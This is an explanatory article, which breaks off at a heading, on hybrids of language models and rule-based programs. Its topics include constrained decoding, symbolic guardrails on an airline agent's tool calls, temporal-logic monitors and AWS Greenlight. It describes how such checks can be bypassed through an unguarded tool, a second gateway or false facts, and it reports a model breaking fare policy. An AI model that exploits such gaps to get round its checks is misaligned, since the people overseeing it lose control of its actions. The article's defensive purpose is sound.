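# Can symbolic agents make language models follow human actions, and what does the models' opacity cost collaboration?

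## What is a symbolic agent, and how can it be joined to a language model?

A symbolic agent is a computer program that chooses its actions by applying explicit, readable rules, goals or plans to stated facts. A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer questions and, when connected to suitable software, take actions. Symbolic methods, the older approach, dominated AI research from the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, then lost ground largely because nobody could write enough rules to cover the situations a program would encounter. Language models can handle nearly anything a person types, but nobody can fully inspect how they arrive at an answer, and the answer may differ from one run to the next. Some engineers therefore build hybrids, in which a language model and a symbolic agent (or a smaller rule-based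 component) share the work.

### How a language model produces text and acts

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text about as long as a short word. Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where *T* is the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

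Suppose a customer asks an airline's model to cancel a ticket, and the model can start either a refusal, with a score of 2, or a cancellation, with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the refusal has a probability of 73% and the cancellation 27%, so the same request can end differently each time. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of a cancellation drops to 12%. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, which should remove the randomness.

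In practice, a language model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes 1,000 runs of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature zero, which produced 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth, where 992 runs continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The texts differed because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server processes many people's requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. Other people's requests can therefore change which of two almost equally likely tokens the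 model picks. When the engineers rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affected the results, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

Such small differences matter more in models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In these models, a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different line of reasoning and change the accuracy of the result, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Some models also don't let customers lower the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* lists temperature among the settings that have no effect on this model. Even a model that always gives the same output can repeat the same mistake.

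To do more than produce text, the model needs a tool call, a structured request for other software to do something. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's Claude models never run anything themselves. The model emits the request, ordinary code carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to read. An airline's model might request the details of a booking, read them, and then request that the booking be cancelled. Some tools, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers, but the customer's own application runs the tools that the customer defines. The airline's programmers can therefore add a check between the model's request and the action.

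A tool call is itself text, so it is subject to all the randomness of sampling. But sampling is only part of the reason one instruction can lead to different acts. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), a study of models that operate a computer, also considers changes in the environment, ambiguous instructions, and the different plans a model may adopt from run to run. Fixing the arithmetic does not remove these other causes.

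### A symbolic agent in miniature

A rescue drone gives a compact example of the other kind of program. Winikoff, in *LLM-Symbolic Systems* (2026), describes one that supports a search team. Take three facts about its situation:

- An injured civilian has asked the drone to stay.
- The drone has detected another civilian and has not yet checked on them.
- There is a new high-priority area to explore.

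The single rule is to do the open task that ranks highest in a fixed order: charge a low battery, support first responders, check on a newly detected civilian, support civilians, explore. The battery is not low and no first responder has asked for anything, so the program skips those tasks. There is an unchecked civilian, so it flies there. It can also keep a trace, which records the facts and the rule that led to the decision, so that anyone who has it can redo the derivation by hand.

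Winikoff, a computer scientist at Victoria University of Wellington, described this situation in plain English to two language models of late 2025. ChatGPT, running GPT 5.2, chose correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recommended staying with the injured civilian, although its own summary of the priorities at the end of the session had them in the right order. That was the only error either model made in six situations. But when Winikoff reversed the priorities, so that exploring came first, both models recommended delivering food and water in a case where the reversed order called for exploring. A symbolic agent would have followed the reversed order. Perhaps the models relied on what a rescue drone would sensibly do rather than on the stated order, but the test has too few questions to settle that.

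Winikoff also asked whether the drone should finish a delivery with its battery half empty, but hadn't specified what counts as low. A symbolic program would have had trouble with this question because it can't derive anything from "low" until someone defines it as a number. Both models treated 50% as enough, which is reasonable unless the destination is far away.

Larger symbolic agents have more structure than a list of priorities. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent keeps explicit records of its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to, and uses them to select its next step. Soar is a cognitive architecture, which is a general design for a mind in software. It uses if-then rules to propose and select steps, and sets up a subgoal whenever the rules leave the choice open. ACT-R, a cognitive architecture from psychology, combines if-then rules with a model of human memory to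 reproduce how people perform a task, including their delays and errors.

### The airline agent and its cancellation rule

An airline's service desk needs both kinds of ability. In the public benchmark τ²-bench, one language model works at such a desk while a second plays the customer. The model under test can look up, book, change and cancel flights through tool calls, and it receives a policy, the written rules it is meant to obey. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends the benchmark's predecessor, τ-bench, for studying reliability because its conversations run over many turns and its rules are explicit.

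The rule on cancellations is this. The agent may cancel a booking only if the passenger has flown no segment of it, and only if one of four further conditions holds: the booking is less than 24 hours old, the airline cancelled the flight, the cabin is business class, or the passenger's insurance covers the reason for cancelling. A programmer might write it as

`may_cancel = not flown and (age < 24h or airline_cancelled or business or insured_reason)`

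The booking software does not enforce any of the policy, as the policy document warns twice (*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, 2026). It will therefore carry out a forbidden cancellation if a model requests one.

Suppose a customer booked an uninsured economy ticket at 1 p.m. on 14 May and asks to cancel it at 3 p.m. on 15 May. The flight has not yet departed, and the airline has not cancelled it. The booking is 26 hours old, none of the four conditions holds, and the program rejects the request. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview got a similar case wrong. The booking was between 24 and 48 hours old, and the customer claimed that someone had already approved the cancellation. Winikoff found in the published record of the conversation that the model had compared the dates and ignored the time of day.

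A program can easily subtract one time from another, but getting the facts is harder. In another of Winikoff's cases, the customer wanted to cancel a business-class ticket for a flight that had already left without them. The policy allows this because the passenger had not used the ticket, but the same model failed to cancel. A program that treats every past departure as "flown" would make the same mistake, and Winikoff's list of what a reservation records has no entry for whether the passenger boarded. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports removing an automatic refusal for flown segments from its own rules because the benchmark's reference solutions contradicted it, possibly in cases like this one. The insurance condition is harder still for a program working alone, because the reason for cancelling exists only in what the customer says. Something has to turn a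 rambling story about a sick child into a category that the insurance does or does not cover, which language models are good at.

### Three ways to join them

Winikoff distinguishes three architectures by which component is in charge.

With the **language model on top**, the model runs the conversation and calls symbolic modules as tools. Before it cancels a booking, it sends the booking number and the customer's reason to a module that applies the rule and returns a verdict. Winikoff favours this arrangement for the airline because the whole interaction is in natural language and the policy only needs checking when the model is about to act. The model may fail to call the module, but programmers can prevent this by building the check into the cancellation tool, so that no request bypasses it.

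Winikoff examined 50 of Qwen3's 200 recorded conversations and found seven failures. In three the model misapplied the policy, in two it handed the customer to a human colleague unnecessarily, in one it appears to have cancelled three flights instead of two, and in the last the benchmark's own marking looks wrong. He concludes that simple symbolic checks would easily avoid the policy errors. That seems right for two of them, the 24-hour case and a change to a ticket that nobody may change, where a check would have blocked the request. It is less clear for the unused business-class ticket, because the model failed to make a cancellation it should have made, and a check that only blocks requests can't correct an omission. A module that the model consulted beforehand could have helped, provided that it had a record that the passenger had never boarded.

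With the **symbolic agent on top**, the program holds the plan: identify the customer, find the booking, establish the reason, apply the rule, act. It calls the language model only to turn the customer's messages into facts and its own decisions into sentences. Winikoff's example is ChatBDI, a 2025 system whose motto is "Think BDI, talk LLM". The model has no direct access to the bookings, so it cannot cancel one on its own. It can still do damage by recording the wrong reason for cancelling, because the program will then apply the rule correctly to false information. A customer whose request fits none of the plans gets no further, which is a long-standing weakness of symbolic systems.

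The third option is to make the **model and the symbolic agent peers**, each able to call the other. During a conversation, the model could call the symbolic agent to rule on a cancellation, and the symbolic agent, if it had no reason on file, could call the model to get one from the customer. This design suits conversations that move between topics, but it presumably makes it harder for engineers to establish in advance which component will decide a given step.

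Winikoff does not recommend that every developer build a hybrid. He considers language models a poor match for safety-critical tasks. If a task needs no conversation, developers can have a language model write an ordinary program beforehand, which people can inspect and test, instead of including the model in the running system. A hybrid also requires that part of the task can be put into rules and that the organisation has the expertise, time and money to do so.

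### Three senses of following human actions

People who want a language model to follow human actions may mean different things. One is **rule-following**, where the system keeps to rules that people wrote. Experimenters can test this by comparing its actions with those rules. Another is **human-likeness**, where the system chooses as people do in the same situation. To test this, experimenters compare its choices with records of real ones, including poor choices. A third is **responsiveness**, where the system adjusts to what a human partner has just said or done. To test this, experimenters change the partner's behaviour and watch whether the system's behaviour changes to suit.

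The unchangeable ticket shows how much rule-following, responsiveness and human-likeness can diverge. A customer with a basic economy fare describes a very difficult personal situation and asks to change the flight, which the policy forbids. A hybrid could block the change and answer every further message with the same one-line refusal. It would follow the rules perfectly but would not be responsive at all. If the customer asked what was still possible, it would repeat the refusal, even though the policy lets anyone change cabin class for the difference in price. It may not be human-like either, if most clerks would bend the rule for such a customer or at least ask a supervisor.

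Qwen3 changed the booking, which broke the rule but gave the customer what they had asked for. A soft-hearted clerk might have done the same. The outcome alone does not show whether the model changed the booking because of the customer's hardship story or because it misapplied the fare conditions and would have changed anybody's ticket. To find out, someone would have to run the case again without the story. To judge whether the act was human-like, they would also need to know what real clerks do when they hear such a story, and a policy document does not contain that information.

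## How can rules restrict what a model says or does?

Qwen3 was able to change the basic economy ticket only because the booking software carries out whatever the model requests. A rule can stop such a mistake by removing some of the tokens the model could choose next as it writes, or by blocking the request once it is written. In *Hybrid AI Patterns*, a catalogue of thirteen ways to couple language models with rules, Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) call this approach "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose". The rules may accept a proposal, refuse it with a reason, or narrow it.

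### Removing tokens while the model writes

Constrained decoding means generating text while removing, at each step, every continuation that a formal grammar or rule forbids. Suppose a model is choosing how to handle a customer's request. It gives "cancel" a probability of 0.6, "refuse" 0.3 and "transfer" 0.1, and a rule forbids cancelling. The software sets the probability of "cancel" to zero, which engineers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

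$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{u \in A} p(u)}$$

Here *A* is the set of allowed tokens and *t* is one of them. The allowed tokens' probabilities add up to 0.4, so "refuse" rises to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and "transfer" to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The probability of "cancel" stays at zero, whatever the temperature setting and whatever the customer says.

In most applications, a grammar determines which tokens are allowed. A grammar is a set of rules that defines which texts are well formed, such as valid tool calls. A program called a parser applies the grammar to what the model has written so far and rejects any next token that would make a valid text impossible. The model's tokens don't line up with the grammar's symbols, because a token may cover half a symbol or several at once. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes this mismatch as the chief source of complexity in such systems.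 In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a grammar with the operators `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. When the model has written "bv", the parser has not yet received a complete operator. But the lexer, a second component that assembles characters into symbols, has already narrowed the options to these three operators, so the next token must begin with "a", "l" or "o".

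Constrained decoding is common in commercial products, including OpenAI's programming interface, according to *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its main use is to guarantee a format. It can ensure that a cancellation request contains a booking number and a reason from a fixed list, but the request has the same format whether the booking is two hours old or 26. The airline's software could look up the booking first and remove "cancel" from the model's options, but then the lookup enforces the policy and the mask only passes on the result. The mask is even weaker in free conversation, because a model that can't write "cancel" can still write "I've voided your ticket".

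A grammar can also be too narrow. If it has no entry for handing the customer to a human colleague, the model has to give some other reply, even an unsuitable one. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) studies this kind of mismatch in computer code. In its experiments, a constraint that matched the desired code helped Gemma-2-2B more than the larger Qwen-2.5-32B.

### Why masking distorts the choice among valid answers

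In the three-word example, masking preserved the relative probabilities of the permitted options, so "refuse" was three times as likely as "transfer" both before and after. Masking does not preserve them over a longer text, because a token can be valid now even when the model is unlikely to complete the text validly from there.

Suppose a model begins its reply with token A 90% of the time and token B 10% of the time. Without constraints, it reaches a valid ending only 1% of the time after A, but always after B. In 1,000 unconstrained replies, about 900 begin with A, of which 9 are valid, and 100 begin with B, all of them valid. So about 92% of the valid replies (100 of 109) begin with B. With masking, 90% of replies begin with A instead, because both tokens can lead to a valid text and the mask allows both. After A, the model has to follow one of the rare valid paths, because the mask removes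 the others.

In the airline's case, A might be the start of a cancellation request and B the start of a refusal. Suppose the grammar requires every cancellation request to include an approval code, which the model would rarely write unprompted. Masking will force the model to include one. Nine in ten replies will then be cancellation requests with a correctly formatted code, even if nobody has approved the cancellation.

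The exact calculation needs one more quantity. Let $v(t)$ be the probability that the model, left to itself, would finish with a valid text after choosing token *t*. Then

$$p(t \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(t)\,v(t)}{\sum_u p(u)\,v(u)}$$

For B this gives 0.1 / (0.009 + 0.1), or about 0.92. Masking in effect replaces every $v(t)$ above zero with 1.

Özgü and colleagues give an even simpler example. A grammar accepts strings of five binary digits, but a string that starts with 0 may only continue with zeros. The 17 valid strings are therefore 00000 and the sixteen that start with 1. A model that picks every digit at random should produce each of them with probability 1/17. Under masking, it starts with 0 half the time and can then add only zeros, so it produces 00000 with probability 1/2.

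*AdapTrack* (2025) states the goal as preserving the relative likelihood of valid texts, so if one is twice as likely as another under the original model, it should remain twice as likely under the constraint. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) extends the analysis to speculative decoding, a faster way to generate text by drafting several tokens and then verifying them.

The distortion matters when some permitted options are better than others and the designer relies on the model to choose well among them. For instance, masking a model's answers to fit a questionnaire's format may change which answer the model gives. The distortion doesn't matter to someone who only wants to prevent a forbidden output, because that output is impossible either way.

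### Ways to correct the distortion

The obvious remedy is rejection sampling, which lets the model write freely and discards every invalid text. It gives exactly the right distribution. In the example with A and B, 10.9% of attempts succeed, so a valid text takes about nine attempts on average. A stricter grammar can make the success rate too low for the method to be usable.

Calculating $v(t)$ directly would avoid the waste, but Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that this is intractable in general. They construct a model that first writes *m* random binary digits, each standing for "true" or "false" in a logical formula. If the digits make the formula true, the model stops immediately. Otherwise, it writes another symbol first. The probability that the text ends right after the digits is the number of solutions of the formula divided by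 $2^m$. Calculating that probability therefore amounts to counting the solutions, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. So even a constraint as simple as "end at exactly this length" is hard for some models. The result concerns the worst case, and some constraints remain easy. A fixed opening, for example, needs no lookahead because the model can start from it.

Practical methods therefore estimate $v(t)$ or work around it. Sequential Monte Carlo develops several weighted partial texts in parallel, repeatedly copying the promising ones and dropping the others. It approaches the correct distribution as the number of texts grows, but it may need many. Dang and colleagues reduce the number by looking ahead. They convert the constraint into a finite automaton, a network of states with permitted moves between them, and work backwards from the valid endings to find which states can still reach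 one. They then add a simpler statistical model that approximates how likely the language model is to take each route. In their tests on function calls, database queries and sentences with required keywords, this method came close to the correct distribution with significantly fewer parallel texts.

The backward pass also solves a problem that ordinary masking does not solve. A model writing JSON data can keep opening brackets forever, since each one is valid as long as it could be closed later. If the text reaches its maximum length before the model closes them, the result is invalid even though the mask allowed every token. Dang and colleagues allow a token only if a valid ending still fits in the remaining length.

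Özgü and colleagues aim for speed with a method called SHIM. They generate 1,000 unconstrained texts with the language model, record the state of the parser and lexer at every token, and note whether each finished text was valid. They train a small statistical model on these records to estimate $v(t)$. During generation, the software multiplies each allowed token's probability by that estimate. In the example above, an accurate estimate would multiply 0.9 by 0.01 and 0.1 by 1, which restores the 92% for B.

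They tested SHIM with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a small model from 2023, on 14 grammars for bit-vector formulas, which describe operations on binary numbers. They measured how far each method's distribution was from the correct one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. SHIM's divergence was four to five times lower than masking's on average. The simpler of its two full versions took 2.52 seconds per text, compared with 2.97 for masking, possibly because masking's short-sighted choices forced the model into longer texts. ASAp, an earlier method that learns from its own failed attempts, took 16.62 seconds and had about ten times SHIM's divergence, but it improves with more samples and they stopped it after 100 per grammar. The evidence from database queries is thinner, because they tested only four and plain masking did best on one.

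*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model itself with the mask in place, rewarding complete outputs and penalizing large departures from the original model. This can produce better valid outputs, but it is not designed to reproduce the original model's preferences.

### Checking a tool call before it runs

For the airline's policy, a rule is more useful between the tool call and the booking software. A symbolic guardrail is a check in ordinary program code that uses a fixed rule to allow or block a model's output or tool call. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) contrast it with a neural guardrail, usually a second language model that judges the first. A neural guardrail can handle vaguer rules, but it can also make mistakes, so it makes a forbidden act less likely without ruling it out.

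Hong and colleagues list six symbolic guardrails, with examples from an airline:

- **API validation** checks the details of a call against stored data. (An API is the interface through which one program calls another.) Before a cancellation, the code verifies that the ticket belongs to the customer who is asking.
- **Schema constraints** reject any output that is neither a correctly formatted tool call nor a message to the customer. Constrained decoding can enforce the same requirement earlier, during writing.
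- **Temporal logic** governs the order of events, for example by blocking all other tools until the customer has proved their identity.
- **Information-flow control** limits where data can go. It can keep other passengers' details from ever reaching the model.
- **User confirmation** makes the program itself ask the customer before a cancellation, so that the model cannot merely claim that the customer agreed.
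- **Response templates** replace the model's words with a fixed text. After a cancellation, the customer sees a standard summary, which a model cannot embellish.

The cancellation rule can use nearly all of them. In simplified code, a guarded cancellation tool might work like this:

```
request: cancel(booking_id, reason)

1. reject unless booking_id and reason have the right format
2. reject unless authenticate_user has succeeded
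3. booking = look_up(booking_id)
   reject unless booking.owner == authenticated_user
4. age = now - booking.created
   insured_reason = booking.insured and reason in covered_reasons
   reject unless not flown and
      (age < 24h or airline_cancelled or business or insured_reason)
5. show the booking; reject unless the customer presses "Confirm"
6. cancel the booking and show the standard summary
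```

Step 1 is a schema constraint, step 2 is a rule about order, and steps 3 and 4 are API validation. Step 5 is a request for confirmation, and step 6 ends with a template. The lookup tools would enforce information-flow control by returning only the authenticated customer's own records.

If the customer has logged in and owns the booking, a request to cancel the uninsured economy ticket from 14 May passes the first three steps and fails the fourth. The model receives the refusal and can try something else. A customer who insists that someone has already approved the cancellation gets the same result, because the code has no variable for such a claim.

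An insured ticket is less straightforward because the code relies on the reason the model records. If a customer says only that they no longer feel like travelling and the model records "illness", the code will allow the cancellation. Handschuh and colleagues reduce this risk by making the model quote the source for each fact it reports. A separate program checks that the quotation appears word for word in the source. This catches invented quotations but does not show whether the customer was telling the truth.

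Facts can also be missing. FrameX, the rule engine that Handschuh and colleagues use, treats a missing fact as unknown unless the programmer has declared otherwise. That would help with the business-class passenger who never boarded. If no record shows whether they flew, a program that keeps "unknown" as a separate value can pass the case to a person instead of guessing.

### How much of a policy can code enforce?

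Hong and colleagues went through three policies sentence by sentence: the customer-service policies of τ²-bench, the rules for an in-car voice assistant, and a policy for an assistant that works with medical records. After setting aside sentences that imposed no requirement on the agent's behaviour, they judged that symbolic guardrails could enforce 42 of 51 requirements in τ²-bench, 17 of 18 for the car and 34 of 57 for the medical assistant, or 74% overall. Only five of these 93 enforceable requirements, all medical, needed temporal logic or information-flow control, and simpler guardrails could handle the rest.

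The medical figures deserve less weight, because language models wrote that policy for the study. Counting requirements also treats a minor formality as equal to a ban on leaking patient data. Even so, the airline's most expensive mistakes, such as refunding a used ticket, seem to be among the easiest to prevent in code.

Four kinds of requirements were hard to enforce with code. Some concerned tone, such as remaining neutral. Others prohibited the agent from inventing information, or required it to collect details in a certain order. The last kind needed common sense. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but customers can ask in many ways. A programmer could block the compensation tool until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This rule is easy to enforce, but it would turn away a customer who writes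 "I want my money back for the hotel".

Many organisations would first have to write down rules precise enough to check. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of AI agents and found that 61% gave the agent no such rules, while another 24% stated only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word. Code cannot enforce such a goal until someone decides what counts as unsafe.

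### Rules about order over time

Checking the age of a booking requires only present facts, but the rule "no other tool until the customer has authenticated" also depends on what happened earlier. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express such rules. Wayne (2026) explains three temporal operators in *What TLA+ can and can't check*. "Always P" means P is true now and in every future state, "next P" means P is true in the next state, and "eventually P" means P is true now or in at least one future state.

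For the airline, let *s* mean that authentication succeeds in the current step, *c* that some other tool runs in the current step, and *a* that authentication has succeeded in an earlier step. At the start, *a* is false. Writing "always" as □ and the next value of *a* as *a′*, the rule becomes

$$\square\,(a' \leftrightarrow (a \lor s)) \quad\text{and}\quad \square\,(c \rightarrow a)$$

The left-hand formula updates the record, making *a* true in the next step if and only if it is already true or authentication succeeds now. The right-hand formula prohibits any other tool from running unless authentication has already succeeded.

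A program can enforce this with a state machine, which stores only which of a few states it is in. This one needs two states.

| State | Event | Response | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | Model calls `authenticate_user` | Run it | Locked until it succeeds |
| Locked | Authentication succeeds | Record the customer's identity | Open |
| Locked | Model calls any other tool | Block it | Locked |
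| Open | Model calls any tool | Pass it to the other checks | Open |

If the model tries to look up a booking before the customer has authenticated, the machine blocks the call. A wrong password leaves the machine locked, while a successful authentication unlocks it and allows the lookup. If the same customer then asks about a neighbour's booking, the machine is still unlocked, so only the ownership check in step 3 stops the request.

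The table also shows how a proof can cover every possible conversation without anyone testing them one by one. The machine starts locked, blocks every tool except the authentication tool while it is locked, and unlocks only when authentication succeeds. So no sequence of events can include a call to any other tool before authentication succeeds.

According to Hong and colleagues, AgentSpec is one of several systems that use temporal logic to constrain the order of an agent's tool calls. Such a monitor works well for "never" and "not before" rules, because it can block the step that would break them. It can't enforce "eventually" rules in the same way. If a policy requires the agent to answer the customer eventually, no single step breaks the rule, because the answer might still come. A monitor could enforce a deadline, but it would need some way to produce the answer besides blocking steps.

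### AWS Greenlight

Commercial services now combine such checks. In December 2026, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, launched a preview of Greenlight, which examines each tool call an agent makes and blocks those that break a company's rules. Delta Air Lines plans to use it to verify that its agents follow its policies, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules*.

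Greenlight starts by denying access to every tool and network destination. The company chooses which connections to allow and provides documents such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. A language model drafts rules from these documents. Automated reasoning, which uses mathematical logic to work out what follows from a set of rules, then checks for conflicting rules and for ways the agent could reach resources it isn't approved to use. Before accepting a rule change, a team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. The finished rules run outside the agent's software, where the agent can't alter them.

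Such rules can run in AgentCore Gateway, a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. AWS explains that once a company attaches a policy, the gateway blocks every call that no rule permits. The rules are written in Cedar, a language that people can read and programs can analyse.

Gateways of this kind existed before Greenlight, but in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026), a Chinese trade report on the launch, the analyst Frank Dickson lists what he thinks the service adds. Before a rule takes effect, a solver, which is a program that searches for a case in which a statement fails, considers every order in which an agent could call its tools. Rules can also depend on what has already happened in a task. The service also looks for permissions that are harmless alone but dangerous together. For example, an airline may have good reasons to let an agent read the passenger list or send emails, but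 an agent that can do both could leak the list.

*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) quotes AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, arguing for the service. He said that an agent that makes an error in 0.1% of steps will complete 1,000 steps without an error only about 35% of the time. The figure is nearly right, since 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37, but the calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task. Agents can sometimes detect and correct a mistake. Greenlight also stops only errors that break a rule, so if the model books a permitted flight on the wrong day, the call may pass every check.

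### What a check can guarantee

If every cancellation has to go through the guarded tool and the code works as written, a cancellation can happen only if the recorded facts satisfied the rule when the code checked them. This is true whichever language model the airline uses, whatever its internal reasoning, and however cleverly a customer manipulates the model. People can rely on this guarantee without understanding the model, which is a major advantage when the model is opaque.

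The guarantee fails if the agent can cancel a ticket another way, such as by reaching the database directly or using an older tool that lacks the check. According to Dickson, Greenlight acknowledges a similar limit in its documentation: its analysis covers the gateway that the company names and does not rule out the agent reaching another one.

A veto also cannot ensure that the task gets done, as the case of the unused business-class ticket showed. A gateway that rejected every call would satisfy every prohibition in the airline's policy without helping any customer.

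Rules can also fail when the facts they rely on are wrong or missing. If the identity check wrongly returns "verified", every later step may comply with the rules and still expose someone else's booking. Dickson notes that Greenlight's proof doesn't cover this kind of error, because the analysis assumes the tools' reports are correct. Greenlight also has no information about who is a manager unless a rule or tool call provides it, and a rule written for one spelling of a value will miss another.

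### Translating a policy into rules

Even with true facts and no way around the check, the rule itself may be wrong. Someone has to turn the airline's prose into code, and small slips can change its meaning. Suppose a programmer leaves out the brackets in the cancellation rule:

`may_cancel = not flown and age < 24h or airline_cancelled or business or insured_reason`

Most programming languages apply "and" before "or", so the condition that nobody has flown applies only to bookings less than 24 hours old. A business-class passenger could fly to their destination and then cancel the whole booking. The faulty rule doesn't contradict itself, so a search for conflicts might find nothing wrong.

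Automated reasoning can find the error, but only if an engineer thinks to ask the right question. If the engineer asked whether the rule ever permits the cancellation of a booking with a flown segment, the solver would return the business-class passenger as a counterexample. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out in *The proof is in the spec* that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing the right specification and assumptions becomes the bottleneck. Dickson says much the same of Greenlight, that mathematics can show a rulebook is consistent but not that it is the right one.

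Automated Reasoning checks, a service in AWS's AI application platform Bedrock, compares a model's answers with a formal policy. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes how the service translates a company's document into logical rules and a list of variables with their types. For the cancellation policy, "less than 24 hours old" would become a condition on a numerical variable, and "the airline cancelled the flight" would become a true-or-false variable. The results depend on how well the policy is defined, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026), which announces tools for improving the policy.

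Handschuh and colleagues treat a model's draft as a proposal that must pass a check before it can run. A program compares the results on a set of cases before and after the change and reports any cases that newly fail. A person then decides whether to adopt the rule. The comparison would expose the missing brackets, provided one of the cases involved a passenger who had already flown.

Measured error rates for translating written policies into rules are hard to find. AWS advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for Automated Reasoning checks, but that is a vendor's upper limit for detecting false statements in a model's answers. It doesn't measure how often the service misstates a policy when translating it. People make mistakes in this translation too. For example, *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* reports having to remove its own automatic refusal for flown segments.

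An error rate would also depend heavily on the test cases. The cancellation rule gives the same answer with or without brackets for every booking that nobody has flown, so the faulty translation would score 100% on a test of 1,000 such bookings. A useful test would need cases near the boundaries of each condition, and judgments from people who know what the airline meant.

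## How can a symbolic controller decide what the model does next?

A guarded cancellation tool acts only when the model requests a cancellation. A controller acts earlier, because it decides the next step and what to ask of the model. In the designs below, the controller is a rule-based program that calls the language model only for parts of the work.

### Requests and receipts

Handschuh and colleagues build all thirteen of their patterns from four moves: request, receipt, accept and ask. For example, an airline customer wants to cancel an insured ticket and has written three paragraphs about a sick child. Whenever a cancellation is open and no reason is on file, a rule in the controller issues a *request*, which contains the message and a question about which category of reason it gives. A separate program, the host, calls the model and files the answer as a *receipt*, a dated record attached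 to the request. Another rule determines whether to *accept* the proposed category, for instance only if it is on the insurer's list. If the model returns nothing acceptable, the controller can *ask* by deriving a question for a person, here the customer. The reply is recorded as another receipt.

The catalogue's first principle is that model text is data. The rule engine stores a reply as a value and never runs it. If the model writes "approved, skip the remaining checks", nothing happens unless a rule reads that field. The model can still do harm through the fields that rules read, for example by recording an illness that the customer never mentioned.

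The host carries out each request at most once. A second attempt needs a new number, so the record shows both attempts. The host also stores every answer with its date, model and prompt, so a team can reproduce an old case without calling the model again. The model still generates a new answer for the next customer.

A controller must also distinguish between the reasons an answer may be missing. The call may fail, the reply may have the wrong format, the model may classify the customer's words as unclear, or the rules may lack a fact. Handschuh and colleagues inspected a hackathon system whose code recorded "yes" when the model was unreachable, so the rules treated a technical fault as a positive verdict.

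### One dialogue, turn by turn

In the pattern "Rules Steer the Model", the rules structure a whole conversation. The catalogue's example is a short dialogue flow for a university admissions desk.

The rules first derive that the active step is the choice of programme. This step has a question, "Which Master do you mean?", and a criterion, whether the person names Business Innovation or Management. The controller passes the question to a dialogue model, which phrases it for the applicant. In the recorded run, the applicant answers "the Master". The controller sends this answer and the criterion to a second model, the judge, which returns the verdict "not answered" and gives as its reason that the answer mentions neither programme. The step allows two attempts, so the rules call for another one, and the dialogue model rephrases the question in light of the judge's reason. From there, the verdicts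 determine the path:

| Step | "Answered" | "Not answered" or "unclear" | No attempts left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme | Go to the language step | Ask again, twice in all | Hand over to an admissions officer |
| English certificate | Say that the office will check the record | Ask again, three times in all | Say that a C1 certificate is missing |

The controller, rather than either model, picks each step. According to Handschuh and colleagues, a model that runs a long interview from a single prompt skips questions as the list grows. Under the controller's flow it can't skip one, because each step stays open until the judge accepts an answer or the attempts run out. If the dialogue model replies in the wrong format, the controller sends the reply back once and states the problem. A second badly formatted reply ends the conversation.

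The wording of the verdicts can also cause confusion. Suppose a nurse's triage line asks whether the caller has chest pain, and the judge may only reply "yes" or "no". A "no" could mean that the caller has no chest pain or didn't answer. The verdicts "answered" and "not answered" avoid this ambiguity.

How well a flow like this works depends on its criteria. The second step requires a certificate at level C1, the second-highest level on the European scale for languages. An applicant who answers "IELTS 7.0" has named such a certificate, but the judge will accept it only if it can match IELTS scores to that scale. After three rejections, the flow tells the applicant that the certificate is missing, although the rejections show only that a model didn't recognise it. It would be safer to send that branch to the admissions officer as well.

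### Tasks without a script

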